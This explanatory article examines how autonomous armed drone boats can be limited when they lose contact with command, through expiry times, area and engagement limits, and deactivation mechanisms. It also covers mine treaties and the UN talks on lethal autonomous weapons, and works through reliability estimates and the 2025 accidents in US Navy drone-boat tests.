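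They can never finish, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose some exchange of messages guarantees that the generals act together, and that they attack if every message gets through. In the shortest such exchange, the sender of the last message never learns whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack even without it, or the guarantee would fail. The generals could therefore drop the last message and have a shorter exchange that still works, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

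Suppose headquarters wants to send a relief ship through a strait only if an armed boat there has stood down. It sends a recall and asks for a reply. If the boat replies, headquarters can be confident that it has stood down. Otherwise, headquarters can't tell whether the boat obeyed and its reply was lost, or whether it never received the recall. Recall is easier than the generals' problem in one respect, because the boat can obey the first genuine recall it receives without waiting for confirmation, and the ship can wait in port. But no exchange of messages can guarantee that the recall gets through.

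Some boats in a fleet may obey a recall while others fight on. If headquarters recalls forty boats for a ceasefire and each has a 95 per cent chance of receiving the message, two boats miss it on average, and the chance that all forty receive it is only 13 per cent (0.95⁴⁰). An enemy who sees thirty-eight boats withdraw and two attack may well conclude that the ceasefire was a trick. Sending the message three times would almost solve the problem if each attempt had an independent chance of success, but a boat that is within a jammer's range during the first attempt is probably still there five minutes later.

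An expiry time avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a message. If the boats depart with permission to attack that ends at midnight on Friday, headquarters can send the relief ship on Saturday without hearing from them. Headquarters still has to rely on the boats' clocks and software, but engineers can test those in port.

### What a time limit costs

Time-limited authority is permission to use force that ends at a set time unless command renews it. The drawback is that a long outage disarms boats that their commander would have wanted to keep armed.

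To estimate the effect of a time limit, suppose outages last 24 hours on average and follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that an outage ends in the next hour is the same however long it has already lasted. The share of outages longer than t hours is then e^(−t/24). The table also gives yearly totals for a fleet of forty boats that each have one outage a week, or 2,080 outages a year.

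| Time limit | Outages that disarm the boat | Disarmings a year in the fleet | Longest a boat can act after a recall it never hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 37% | about 765 | 1 day |
| 72 hours | 5% | about 104 | 3 days |
| 168 hours | 0.09% | about 2 | 7 days |

On these figures, extending the limit from one day to three seems worthwhile, since it prevents about 660 disarmings a year and adds two days of exposure. Extending it from three days to seven prevents only about 100 more a year and adds another four days of exposure.

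A boat's orders are more likely to become outdated when its time limit is longer or events move faster. Suppose an event that should stop the boats, such as a ceasefire, happens on average once in 100 days. A boat that is out of contact for its whole limit then has about a 1 per cent chance of ending up with outdated orders if the limit is one day, 3 per cent if it is three days and 7 per cent if it is seven. In a war with frequent ceasefires, those chances could be several times higher.

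The table assumes that command renews the authority continuously until the link fails. If command renews it once a day instead, a boat with a 72-hour limit has between 48 and 72 hours left when an outage begins, so the share of outages that disarm it rises from 5 per cent to about 8.6 per cent.

Outage lengths may also vary more than they would under an exponential distribution, because the causes differ so much. Suppose nine outages in ten average 8 hours and the tenth averages 168. The overall average is still 24 hours, but a seven-day limit disarms boats in 3.7 per cent of outages, about forty times as many as before. A one-day limit disarms them in 13 per cent, far fewer than the table's 37 per cent. Extending the limit therefore helps less than the simple calculation suggests, because a boat that has been silent for three days has probably suffered something that won't clear up by the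 seventh. Navies would need a record of how long each outage lasts, as the average alone could be misleading.

A person should also decide on each renewal. If the routine heartbeats that test the link also renewed the fleet's authority, that authority could continue for days just because the radio worked, without anyone checking whether the orders still made sense.

Renewing a boat's authority takes much less data than supervising it. A new expiry time and a code to prove that the message is genuine might fit into a few dozen bytes. A boat under radio silence could receive them without transmitting, and very low frequencies could carry them to a vehicle a little below the surface. Headquarters wouldn't know which boats had received the renewal, but a boat that missed it would lose its permission at the existing expiry time. Missing a recall is much more dangerous, because the boat stays armed.

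### Clocks, areas and counts

A time limit depends on the accuracy of the clock that measures it, but ordinary clock error matters little. A cheap quartz clock might gain or lose 20 parts per million, which is 1.7 seconds a day, or under a minute a month. Headquarters can allow for this by waiting an extra hour before it treats the boats as disarmed.

Clock resets are a bigger danger. A clock that loses power may restart at a default date years in the past, so that authority that should have ended yesterday appears to have years left. If a boat sets its clock from satellite navigation, an enemy could also turn the clock back by broadcasting false signals. Even genuine signals can lead to the wrong date. The original GPS signal restarts its week count from zero every 1,024 weeks, and when it did so in April 2019, some older receivers jumped back almost twenty years. Designers can protect the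 boat by adding a separate counter that only runs forwards and ending authority when either clock reaches the limit. If both lose power, it is safest to treat the authority as expired.

Commanders can also limit authority by area. This keeps a boat from attacking in waters that its commander never assessed, but it doesn't help if civilians move into the area. It also works only if the boat knows its position. Suppose jamming leaves a boat with only its motion sensors, and the error in its estimated position grows by a mile an hour. If it started in the middle of a square 60 miles across, it can't be sure after 30 hours that it is still inside. A careful rule would shrink the permitted area as the error grew, so the boat would eventually lose its authority everywhere, as it would under a time limit.

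A boat can enforce a limit on the number of engagements without outside information, using only a counter that survives a restart. The limit also bounds the damage. Forty boats permitted two attacks each can make at most eighty mistaken attacks, however long they stay out and whatever error they share. But a boat could make both of its attacks months after the war ended, so a count can't replace an expiry time.

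### What mines show

International law has applied limits of this kind to weapons at sea since 1907, when Hague Convention VIII banned unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The convention also bans anchored contact mines unless they become harmless as soon as they break loose, which amounts to a limit by area. Torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed, which is a limit on engagements.

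The convention was weakest on anchored mines that stay in place. It sets no deadline for them and requires governments only to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. The strict one-hour rule therefore applies to a weapon that few navies needed, and the anchored mines they used in huge numbers could legally stay live for the whole war.

In 1996, governments set firmer limits for land mines in Amended Protocol II, which doesn't cover anti-ship mines. When aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines, no more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

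Applied to 1,000 autonomous weapons, this standard would allow up to 100 to remain intact after a month and one to remain dangerous after four months. The backup has to stop 99 of the 100 that the first mechanism missed, which it can do only if the two don't share a cause of failure. If one faulty timer controlled both, most of the 100 could stay dangerous. Self-deactivation as the protocol defines it could avoid this problem, because a part such as a battery runs out for good without needing a timer. This wouldn't work directly on a boat that recharges its batteries from an engine or solar panels, but designers could power the firing circuit from a separate battery that the boat can't recharge.

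This kind of shutdown is permanent, whereas command can restore expired authority with one message. A boat could use both, losing its permission to attack after three days of silence and disabling its weapon for good after two months.

Self-destruct mechanisms have failed more often in the field than their makers claimed. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon put their reliability at 99.99 per cent, which implies about twelve failures. But the Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that a clearance contractor had found well over a thousand unexploded ones in a single sector of Kuwait. Some of these may not have been live, because they had never armed or their batteries had run flat. Even so, the failure rate was probably at least 80 times what the Pentagon had claimed, although it may still have met the treaty's 10 per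 cent standard for self-destruction.

Israel's M85 bomblets, which had a self-destruct fuse, also failed more often in combat than in tests. Earlier tests suggested a failure rate of 1% to 2%. After Israel used the bomblets in Lebanon in 2006, a study by Norwegian People's Aid and Norwegian defence researchers put the rate at about 10%. Test ranges tend to have hard, flat ground and fresh ammunition, which battlefields often lack.

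A boat's weapon controls would face months of salt, cold and vibration, so a navy should expect them also to fail more often in service than in tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a mechanism fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They couldn't run that many trials on whole boats, but they could on the switch that disconnects the weapon, ideally after ageing it in seawater.

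### Where lost weapons end up

In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Turkey and Romania began to find drifting mines in the Black Sea. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. That September a mine exploded against a Romanian minesweeper whose crew was trying to neutralize it, and in December 2023 a cargo ship on its way to a Danube port hit another, injuring two sailors. An anchored mine that met the 1907 standard would have become harmless when its cable broke. At least some of these mines evidently remained live, and they endangered countries that were not in the war.

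Drone boats go astray too. One washed ashore near Sevastopol in September 2022, where Russian forces photographed and then destroyed it. The photographs publicly revealed how Ukraine's drone boats worked, about a month before several of them attacked Sevastopol's harbour. In autumn 2025, fishermen off Trabzon in Turkey found a drone boat that press reports identified as Ukrainian and towed it to harbour, apparently without knowing what it was carrying.

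A boat that has deactivated its weapon may still contain hundreds of kilograms of explosive. Deactivation should stop the boat from attacking or from exploding when someone bumps into it, but fishermen can't tell from outside that the weapon is inactive, and an enemy can still study the boat or reuse its parts. Destroying the boat avoids these problems but could kill anyone alongside. Sinking it in deep water may be the best compromise for most boats, though this leaves explosives and fuel on the seabed and won't work for a boat that has run aground.

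### The treaty talks

Amended Protocol II is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has also hosted the main talks on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, when governments set up a formal group. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated December 18, proposes quite detailed limits. According to the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. They should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and make sure that it "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

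Because the draft joined the two halves of the clause with "and/or", a remote off switch would satisfy it without a built-in mechanism. But nobody can use a remote switch while the fleet is out of contact, when only a built-in mechanism works. The draft also gave no numbers, unlike the land mine rules, so a duration of ninety days would count as a limit just as much as one day.

These limits were still in the draft when the final week of talks began. In a September 1 statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the restrictions on time, space and number of engagements, as well as the ability to deactivate the weapon. Two days later the chair circulated a revised text. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had removed a paragraph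 that dealt partly with manufacturing because some delegations wouldn't accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He left the paragraphs on human control for informal talks that night.

The group adopted its report on the night of September 4. States including Russia and the United States had weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version omits earlier references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch did not list the limits on duration and area or the deactivation clause among the cuts, which suggests that they survived in some form, perhaps with softer wording. The following week, the chair told governments that the report specifies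 how people are to exercise control and judgement, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Removing the word "reliability" could let a state promise that its weapons switch themselves off without ever publishing how often they fail to do so.

The report's definition is more useful for fleets that lose contact. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as covering a combination of weapons and components that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without a human operator intervening. The chair put on record that this depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on intent. Under the report's definition, a boat that chooses its own targets only when its link is down would count as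 autonomous all the time.

The text is not binding, and governments already interpret it differently. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said just before adoption that the paragraph on human control doesn't rule out autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits that a person authorised earlier. Turkey also said that the paragraph doesn't require constant direct control. On that reading, a commander could authorise a month of autonomous patrols in advance, as long as someone had set the limits.

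The next decision was up to the convention's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that it, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted the conference to order negotiations on a binding protocol within one year. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations. But in AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Lex International, a group that funds work on the issue, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents.

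The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise. Governments gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and said that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly in October. The UN's disarmament chief said that a binding instrument was still possible. Even if the group keeps to its schedule, governments will probably not agree on how long an isolated weapon may keep its authority before late 2028, so for now each navy has to set its own time limit.

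### The argument over bounded authority

The argument for a limit is that a commander can't judge conditions far in advance. Someone who sends a boat to attack warships in a strait has to judge how many civilians are likely to be there over the next few days. Without a limit, the boat would still be acting on that judgement a month later, when the commander might no longer stand by it. Article 36 (2025), a British campaign group, lists limits on duration, area and scale among the core elements of meaningful human control. A limit also protects against unforeseen errors, because it doesn't depend on knowing what has gone wrong.

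Several governments resist fixed rules. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued in the 2025 talks that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not an existing legal requirement. It preferred to spell out existing law and the specific measures that help to implement it. An expiry time is a specific measure, and the Pentagon's directive already requires a weapon to finish within the time its commander intended, so the United States seems to object more to the general phrase than to time limits. Russia went further, telling governments in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control.

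The main military objection is again that an enemy could create safe areas by jamming, though here it would have to wait for the boats' authority to expire. If the enemy learns that this happens after 72 hours, it can jam the boats for three days and sail through on the fourth. Outages are also likely to last longest in the heaviest fighting, when an enemy jams hardest and attacks satellites, so the limit would disarm boats when their owner needed them most.

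Commanders can reduce these problems. They could keep the limits secret and vary them between boats, so that the enemy can't tell when the strait is safe and the whole fleet doesn't lose its authority at once. They could send renewals by a one-way broadcast that is hard to jam. They could also let a boat's permission to defend itself last longer than its permission to attack, although a boat that mistakes an approaching fishing vessel for a boarding party could still kill people. None of this helps against an enemy who can block every channel for weeks. A navy that expects such an enemy has to either let its boats' authority expire, which makes them useless, or let them keep fighting when nobody can order them to stop.

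Armed forces have deliberately chosen authority that outlasts contact for one kind of weapon, the nuclear missiles carried by submarines. Each British submarine with nuclear missiles carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which its commander opens if silence from home suggests that Britain has been destroyed. The arrangement deters an enemy because destroying the government wouldn't prevent retaliation, but it relies on the crew to work out whether Britain has really been destroyed.

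A Soviet crew came close to getting a similar judgement wrong. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had been out of contact with Moscow. The United States had told Moscow what the signals meant, but the message doesn't appear to have reached the crew. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with them, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

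Other veterans dispute how close the captain came to firing, and accounts differ on whether he needed Moscow's permission. This is also a single case, and another officer might not have intervened. But the crew could doubt their reading of events and surface to check, while an autonomous boat that mistook practice charges for an attack would have nobody on board to question its mistake.

B-59 had been at sea for almost four weeks when the destroyers found it. Under a seven-day limit, its authority to fire the torpedo would have expired long before then unless Moscow had renewed it, and the submarine's restraint would not have depended on anyone's temper. But the same limit would have left the submarine without its most powerful weapon if the war had been real.

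## Estimating how long the machines will work without people

Limits on a boat's authority protect people while it is working, but commanders also need to know how long it will keep working. Engineers can calculate a boat's chance of finishing a voyage from its failure rate and the length of the voyage. A trustworthy failure rate is much harder to find, because the public record of crewless boats mostly covers voyages lasting days.

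### From failure rate to finished voyages

The simplest assumption is that a boat is equally likely to fail in any hour at sea, however long it has been running. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000. The boat gets through one hour with probability 0.999, two hours with probability 0.999², and the 720 hours in thirty days with probability 0.999⁷²⁰, or about 49 per cent. When the hourly chance is small, a simpler formula gives almost the same answer:

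R(t) = e^(−t/MTBF)

R(t) is the chance of running for t hours without a failure. MTBF, the mean time between failures, is 1,000 operating hours in this example.

A machine is more likely than not to fail before it has run for as long as its MTBF. A boat with an MTBF of 720 hours has only a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of finishing a 720-hour voyage without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance of finishing this one-month voyage, it needs an MTBF of 720 / −ln(0.9), or about 6,830 hours, which is more than nine months.

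| Voyage | Chance of finishing with an MTBF of 6,830 hours | MTBF needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 98% | about 1,600 hours |
| 30 days | 90% | about 6,830 hours |
| 180 days | 53% | about 41,000 hours |
| 1 year | 28% | about 83,000 hours |

Failures are routine in a large fleet. If forty boats each have a 90 per cent chance of finishing, an average of four break down per voyage, and the chance that all forty finish is about 1.5 per cent.

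These figures are for the whole boat, so each part needs a much higher MTBF. Suppose the boat fails if it loses its engine, generator, steering, navigation or main computer, and each of the five has an MTBF of 6,830 hours. Their failure rates add up, so the boat has an MTBF of about 1,370 hours and a 59 per cent chance of finishing thirty days. To raise that chance back to 90 per cent, each part would need an MTBF of about 34,000 hours. Engineers also have to define failure, since a boat that loses one of three cameras can probably carry on.

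### How much testing would prove it

Suppose engineers run several boats for a total of T hours and nothing fails. If the true MTBF is m, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−T/m). The record is convincing only if an inadequate boat would rarely achieve it. For 95 per cent confidence, engineers therefore make the test long enough that a boat with an MTBF of 6,830 hours would pass only 5 per cent of the time, and a worse boat even less often:

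e^(−T/6,830) = 0.05, so T = 6,830 × ln 20 ≈ 20,500 hours

For 80 per cent confidence, ln 5 replaces ln 20 and the test takes about 11,000 hours. By the same formula, known as the zero-failure bound, engineers can be 95 per cent confident after T hours without a failure that the MTBF is at least about T/3. If one failure occurs, they need about 32,400 hours instead of 20,500 to support the same MTBF claim with 95 per cent confidence.

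The U.S. Navy's engine tests for crewless ships were much shorter. In 2021, Congress told the Navy to run an engine system for 720 hours without repair or maintenance before starting to develop large uncrewed surface vessels. The U.S. Navy (2023) announced the first success in December 2023, when a Caterpillar diesel generator completed the 720-hour run on land in Virginia, following 100 hours of preliminary testing. By December 2024, six industry teams had passed with different engine systems. The U.S. Navy (2024) concluded that propulsion was mature enough to power an uncrewed ship for 30 days without maintenance.

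One run of 720 hours without a failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the MTBF is at least 240 hours. An engine with that MTBF would have a 5 per cent chance of finishing another thirty days. Pooling the six runs raises the bound to about 1,440 hours and the chance to 61 per cent, but this treats six different systems as one product. The engines are probably far better than these minimums, because similar diesels have long records on crewed ships, though those ships have mechanics to change the filters.

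The number of attempts each team had also matters. The last test took place between June 19 and September 5, a 78-day window for a 30-day run. Preparation may explain the other 48 days. But if a team could start again after a breakdown, an engine with an MTBF of 720 hours would have a 75 per cent chance of passing within three attempts, compared with 37 per cent on the first. A navy that relies on such tests should therefore record the abandoned runs too.

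### When parts wear out

A constant failure rate is a reasonable approximation for a ship whose crew replaces parts as they wear out, because its parts are of mixed ages. On a crewless boat, nobody replaces the parts, so they all age together. Seals harden, filters clog and salt corrodes connectors, so the boat may be much more likely to fail in its third month than in its first.

Engineers often describe this with the Weibull distribution, which adds one number to the exponential formula:

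R(t) = e^(−(t/η)^β)

The scale, η, is the age by which 63 per cent of the parts have failed. The shape, β, determines how the failure rate changes with age. If β is below 1, the rate falls, as it does when badly made parts fail early and leave the good ones. If β equals 1, the rate is constant and η is the MTBF. If β is above 1, the rate rises as parts wear.

A hypothetical new cooling pump with a β of 3 and an η of 2,000 hours has a 95 per cent chance of surviving its first thirty days. If it does, its chance of surviving the next thirty is 72 per cent, and if it survives those, its chance of surviving another thirty is 41 per cent. Its chance of lasting all ninety days is 28 per cent. An engineer who saw only the first month and assumed a constant failure rate would have predicted 87 per cent.

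Wear also changes how engineers should divide their test hours. With a constant failure rate, 29 boats running for a month each provide as much evidence as one boat running for 29 months. If parts wear out, the month-long tests provide no evidence about the second month. Testing fewer parts for longer can also be more efficient. With a β of 3, doubling the running time provides 2³ = 8 times as much evidence. Four pumps that each ran for sixty days without failing would therefore be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a new pump has at least a 90 per cent chance of lasting thirty days. But this depends on knowing β, because if it were 1, the same test would support that claim with only 57 per cent confidence.

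### How long crewless boats have run at sea

Unlike tests on land, trials at sea expose machinery to waves, salt and marine growth. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress questioned for several years whether the Navy's planned uncrewed ships had software mature enough to operate them and engines reliable enough for ocean crossings. In 2025 the Navy merged its medium and large programmes into one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft.

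The most ambitious test ship is Defiant, a 180-foot vessel that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed to spend up to a year at sea without human intervention. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log, records that the ship sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington state to southern California in five days in September 2025. It then practised refuelling at sea with nobody aboard, using water instead of fuel, and covered another 1,000 miles. Engineers spent part of the winter improving its reliability in port. In late March 2026 the ship was still in acceptance trials for new navigation and machinery-control software, and the log records no voyage lasting months.

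A smaller boat, the 38-foot T38, stayed out longer. Its manufacturer, MARTAC, announced that it had completed eight days off California without an escort, according to MarineLink's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore*. The boat averaged about four knots and met waves of up to ten feet. For two days, some 400 nautical miles offshore, it ran on one engine at a time, which the company says was deliberate. If so, the trial showed that the boat could work on either engine, but not that it could cope with an unexpected breakdown.

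Another company, Blue Water, has run a propulsion system at sea for more than 1,000 hours on a 100-foot vessel, which exposed the system to corrosion and marine growth (Marine Technology News, *Blue Water Surpasses 1000 Hours of Ocean-Based Testing*, 2026). However, the company tested in three shifts a day, which suggests that people were on hand.

Navy engineers have also sent Lightfish, an uncrewed boat, across the Atlantic from South Carolina. NIWC Atlantic, the Navy engineering centre that ran the trial, wanted to prove that people could control such a boat across an ocean. The engineers tracked it from shore, so the crossing is better evidence about long-distance supervision than about operating without contact.

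The Navy is preparing to buy medium-sized vessels after fairly short demonstrations. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026), an opinion article, describes sea tests that seven companies were due to finish in December. Each vessel must be able to travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes 100 hours. Gassler, testifying for the Navy before the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that companies that complete the demonstrations can receive production contracts without further competition, and that the first vessels would be available in fiscal year 2027.

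The table applies the zero-failure bound to each case. The bound assumes that nothing important failed, so it may overstate reliability where the published account comes from the manufacturer.

| Test | Running time | MTBF shown with 95% confidence if nothing failed |
|---|---|---|
| Defiant's two ocean passages | about 230 hours, assuming a steady speed | about 76 hours |
| T38 off California | 192 hours | about 64 hours |
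| Blue Water's propulsion system | 1,000 hours | about 330 hours |
| A voyage at the Navy's required range and speed | 100 hours | about 33 hours |

None of these comes near the 6,830 hours that a thirty-day voyage requires, but the trials were too short to show whether the vessels are reliable. A buyer could get a better estimate by adding up the hours of many identical boats, provided that some stay out long enough to show wear.

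Outside auditors have not publicly filled the gap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has published findings about management. It found that unclear responsibilities were causing confusion in the Navy's work on autonomous systems, and warned that the Navy might not meet the fleet's urgent needs. These findings come from a classified report of March 2025, which GAO says also examined the Navy's experiments at sea, so any failure rates it collected may be secret.

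### Testing while fixing

The zero-failure bound assumes that the machine stays the same throughout the test. With a prototype, engineers find a fault, fix it and carry on, so the machine at the end is better than the one they started with. Reliability growth testing tries to measure that improvement. A common method is the Crow-AMSAA model, which Larry Crow developed in the 1970s at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity. It assumes that the expected number of failures in the first t hours of testing is

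N(t) = λt^β

The constant λ scales the number of failures, and β describes the test programme rather than the ageing of a part. When β is below 1, failures become less frequent as testing goes on. The failure rate at time t is the slope of N(t), which is βN(t)/t, so the current MTBF is t/(βN(t)).

Suppose a programme has 10 failures in its first 1,000 hours of testing and 20 by 4,000 hours. Failures doubled while test time quadrupled, so β is 0.5. The current MTBF is 4,000/(0.5 × 20) = 400 hours. A plain average would give 200 hours, because it counts early faults that engineers have since fixed.

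In this example, the MTBF grows with the square root of the test time. Raising it from 400 hours to 6,830, a 17-fold increase, requires about 290 times as much testing, or 1.17 million hours. Forty boats running day and night would take more than three years to complete it. Engineers could shorten this by redesigning the weakest parts, which would raise the MTBF faster than the curve predicts, but a programme that only fixes each fault as it appears may never reach its target.

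The model also assumes steady test conditions. If testers move from open water to a sheltered harbour, failures may become rarer without any improvement in the boat. It also assumes that fixes work without continually adding new faults. Every boat must receive the fixes, or hours on an unmodified boat will count towards a design it doesn't have. Because of Defiant's changes over the winter, its voyages from September are likewise only partial evidence about the modified ship.

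### The accidents off California

In 2025 the US military had a series of failures while testing small drone boats off California. In May the Navy was launching 30 boats that used Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, when boats rejected their inputs and automatically went idle. People worked overnight to tow them in and finished at nine the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Anduril gave a milder account, reported in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company said that several vessels needed a tow because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed.

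On June 23 a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

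According to a later account by the journalist Katrina Manson, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock had sent the command by accident. It disabled the drone's safety lock, and its autonomy mode came on. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible while it was tied to one. The captain of the towboat had no way to take control. Afterwards, the military had a physical button added to the boats to block accidental commands, and made them display their current mode prominently.

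In July a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed in the water on the other side, according to Reuters, which obtained videos. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the stalled boat adrift as the other approaches at high speed. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both involved software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies.

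None of these explanations involves worn machinery. The faults lay in the software, the connections between systems and the way people used them, so a 720-hour engine test would probably not have revealed them. The July collision also shows that "stop" is a safe state only if the other boats notice the stopped boat and steer around it.

Anduril argues that failures are a normal part of development, and that its critics pick out a few from thousands of tests a year. This fairly describes growth testing. But Anduril would need a record of running hours and failures to show that the failures are becoming rarer, and without the hours outsiders can't calculate an MTBF. The accidents also happened where people could tow a boat home or pull its captain from the water. A distant fleet could lose many of its boats to similar faults.

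### Backups that fail together

The usual protection against breakdowns is redundancy, which means carrying spares. If one unit fails on 10 per cent of missions, two independent units both fail on 1 per cent, and four all fail on 0.01 per cent, or one mission in 10,000. This multiplication is valid only if one unit's failure does not make the others more likely to fail.

Common-cause failures violate that condition. Contaminated fuel can stop both engines, just as the Starlink outage cut off two dozen boats together. Suppose each unit still fails on 10 per cent of missions, but a tenth of those failures have a cause that disables every unit. The shared cause then occurs on 1 per cent of missions, and adding identical spares cannot bring the failure rate below that.

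| Units | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

With four units, the shared cause makes total failure about a hundred times as likely. The third and fourth units add almost no protection, so the money would be better spent on a separate fuel tank or a different kind of radio. Engineers rarely know what share of failures has a common cause, because such failures are too rare to measure in short tests. They have to estimate the share from similar equipment, and the figure of a tenth used here is only an illustration.

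The assumption that machines fail independently is especially doubtful when they run identical software. Two copies of a program do the same thing when they receive the same input, whereas two pumps of the same design have slightly different flaws and seldom break in the same minute. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket went out of control less than a minute after launch because a number in its guidance software grew too large. The backup computer was running the same software and had already shut down for the same reason.

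Boats in different waters receive different inputs, so a software fault won't always stop them all at once. But a fault triggered by a date or order they share can, and so can a faulty update.

### Whether different designs fail independently

A navy could have separate teams each write a version of the software, hoping they would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple missile-defence problem. Each program had to pass an acceptance test. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs.

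Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But programmers who had not compared notes still made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. At least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 130 such cases.

The experiment used students and a small problem, so the tenfold excess may not carry over to a navy's contractors. The effect could be weaker with experienced teams, or stronger if they all work from a flawed specification. Different designs can still be useful, since most programs worked on almost every input where one failed. The result mainly shows that engineers can't calculate how often two programs will fail together by multiplying their failure rates just because different people wrote them.

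Suppose a hidden fault has a 1 per cent chance of disabling every boat of one design during a voyage. If all forty boats share that design, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing the whole fleet. If the navy instead has twenty boats of each of two designs, each with the same risk, and the faults are independent, the chance of losing all forty falls to 0.01 per cent. If joint failures are ten times as common as they would be with independent faults, the chance is 0.1 per cent, still much lower than with a single design. The drawback of using two designs is a chance of about 2 per cent of losing half the fleet.

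Developing and maintaining two designs is expensive. Proving an MTBF of 6,830 hours takes about 20,500 failure-free test hours for one design and about 41,000 for two. Each design also needs its own spare parts, technicians and updates. Splitting a fixed number of growth-testing hours between two designs slows the discovery of faults in each. Different systems also have to work together, which adds connections that can fail, as the California accidents suggest.

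Mixing designs probably makes sense only where a shared failure would be worst. A fleet could use the same hull and engine throughout but carry two kinds of navigation system. The circuit that disconnects the weapon should also be separate from the main computer. The button that the military added after the June accident follows this principle, because a mistaken radio message can't activate it.

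### Faults that nobody sees

A fouled sensor is harder to detect than a stopped engine because it may go on sending readings that look normal, so the boat neither switches to a backup nor reports a fault. In February 2008 a US Air Force B-2 bomber crashed on take-off in Guam after moisture had entered some of its air-pressure sensors. Ground crew had calibrated the sensors while they were wet, so their readings were wrong once they dried out. The flight computers accepted the data and miscalculated the aircraft's speed.

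On a boat, barnacles can muffle a sonar, salt can cloud a camera and a temperature probe can stick at one value. Faults like these distort the reliability figures when nobody notices them. If a sonar stops working on day ten of a thirty-day trial, for example, the trial may be recorded as having no failures. Engineers should therefore inspect and recalibrate the equipment after a trial, even when the boat reported no problems.

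At sea, software can look for readings that don't fit together. Real measurements fluctuate slightly, so a temperature reading that stays identical for hours suggests a stuck probe. If the propeller is turning at its usual speed but satellite positions show the boat moving more slowly than usual, the hull may be fouled or a current may be against it. A sonar can test its receiver with a faint tone of known strength. Comparing two sonars is less useful because barnacles probably grow on both, in which case their readings would still agree and the fault would be missed.

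Backup equipment can also fail without anyone noticing, because nothing depends on it until the main unit breaks. Suppose a spare radio has an MTBF of 6,830 hours. If the boat never tests it during a thirty-day voyage, the radio has a 10 per cent chance of having failed by the end, and an average chance of about 5 per cent over the voyage. With a weekly test and a way to repair or replace a failed radio, the average falls to about 1.2 per cent, and with a daily test to about 0.2 per cent. A crewless boat usually can't make the repair, but if a test shows that the spare has failed, it can turn for home while its main radio still works.

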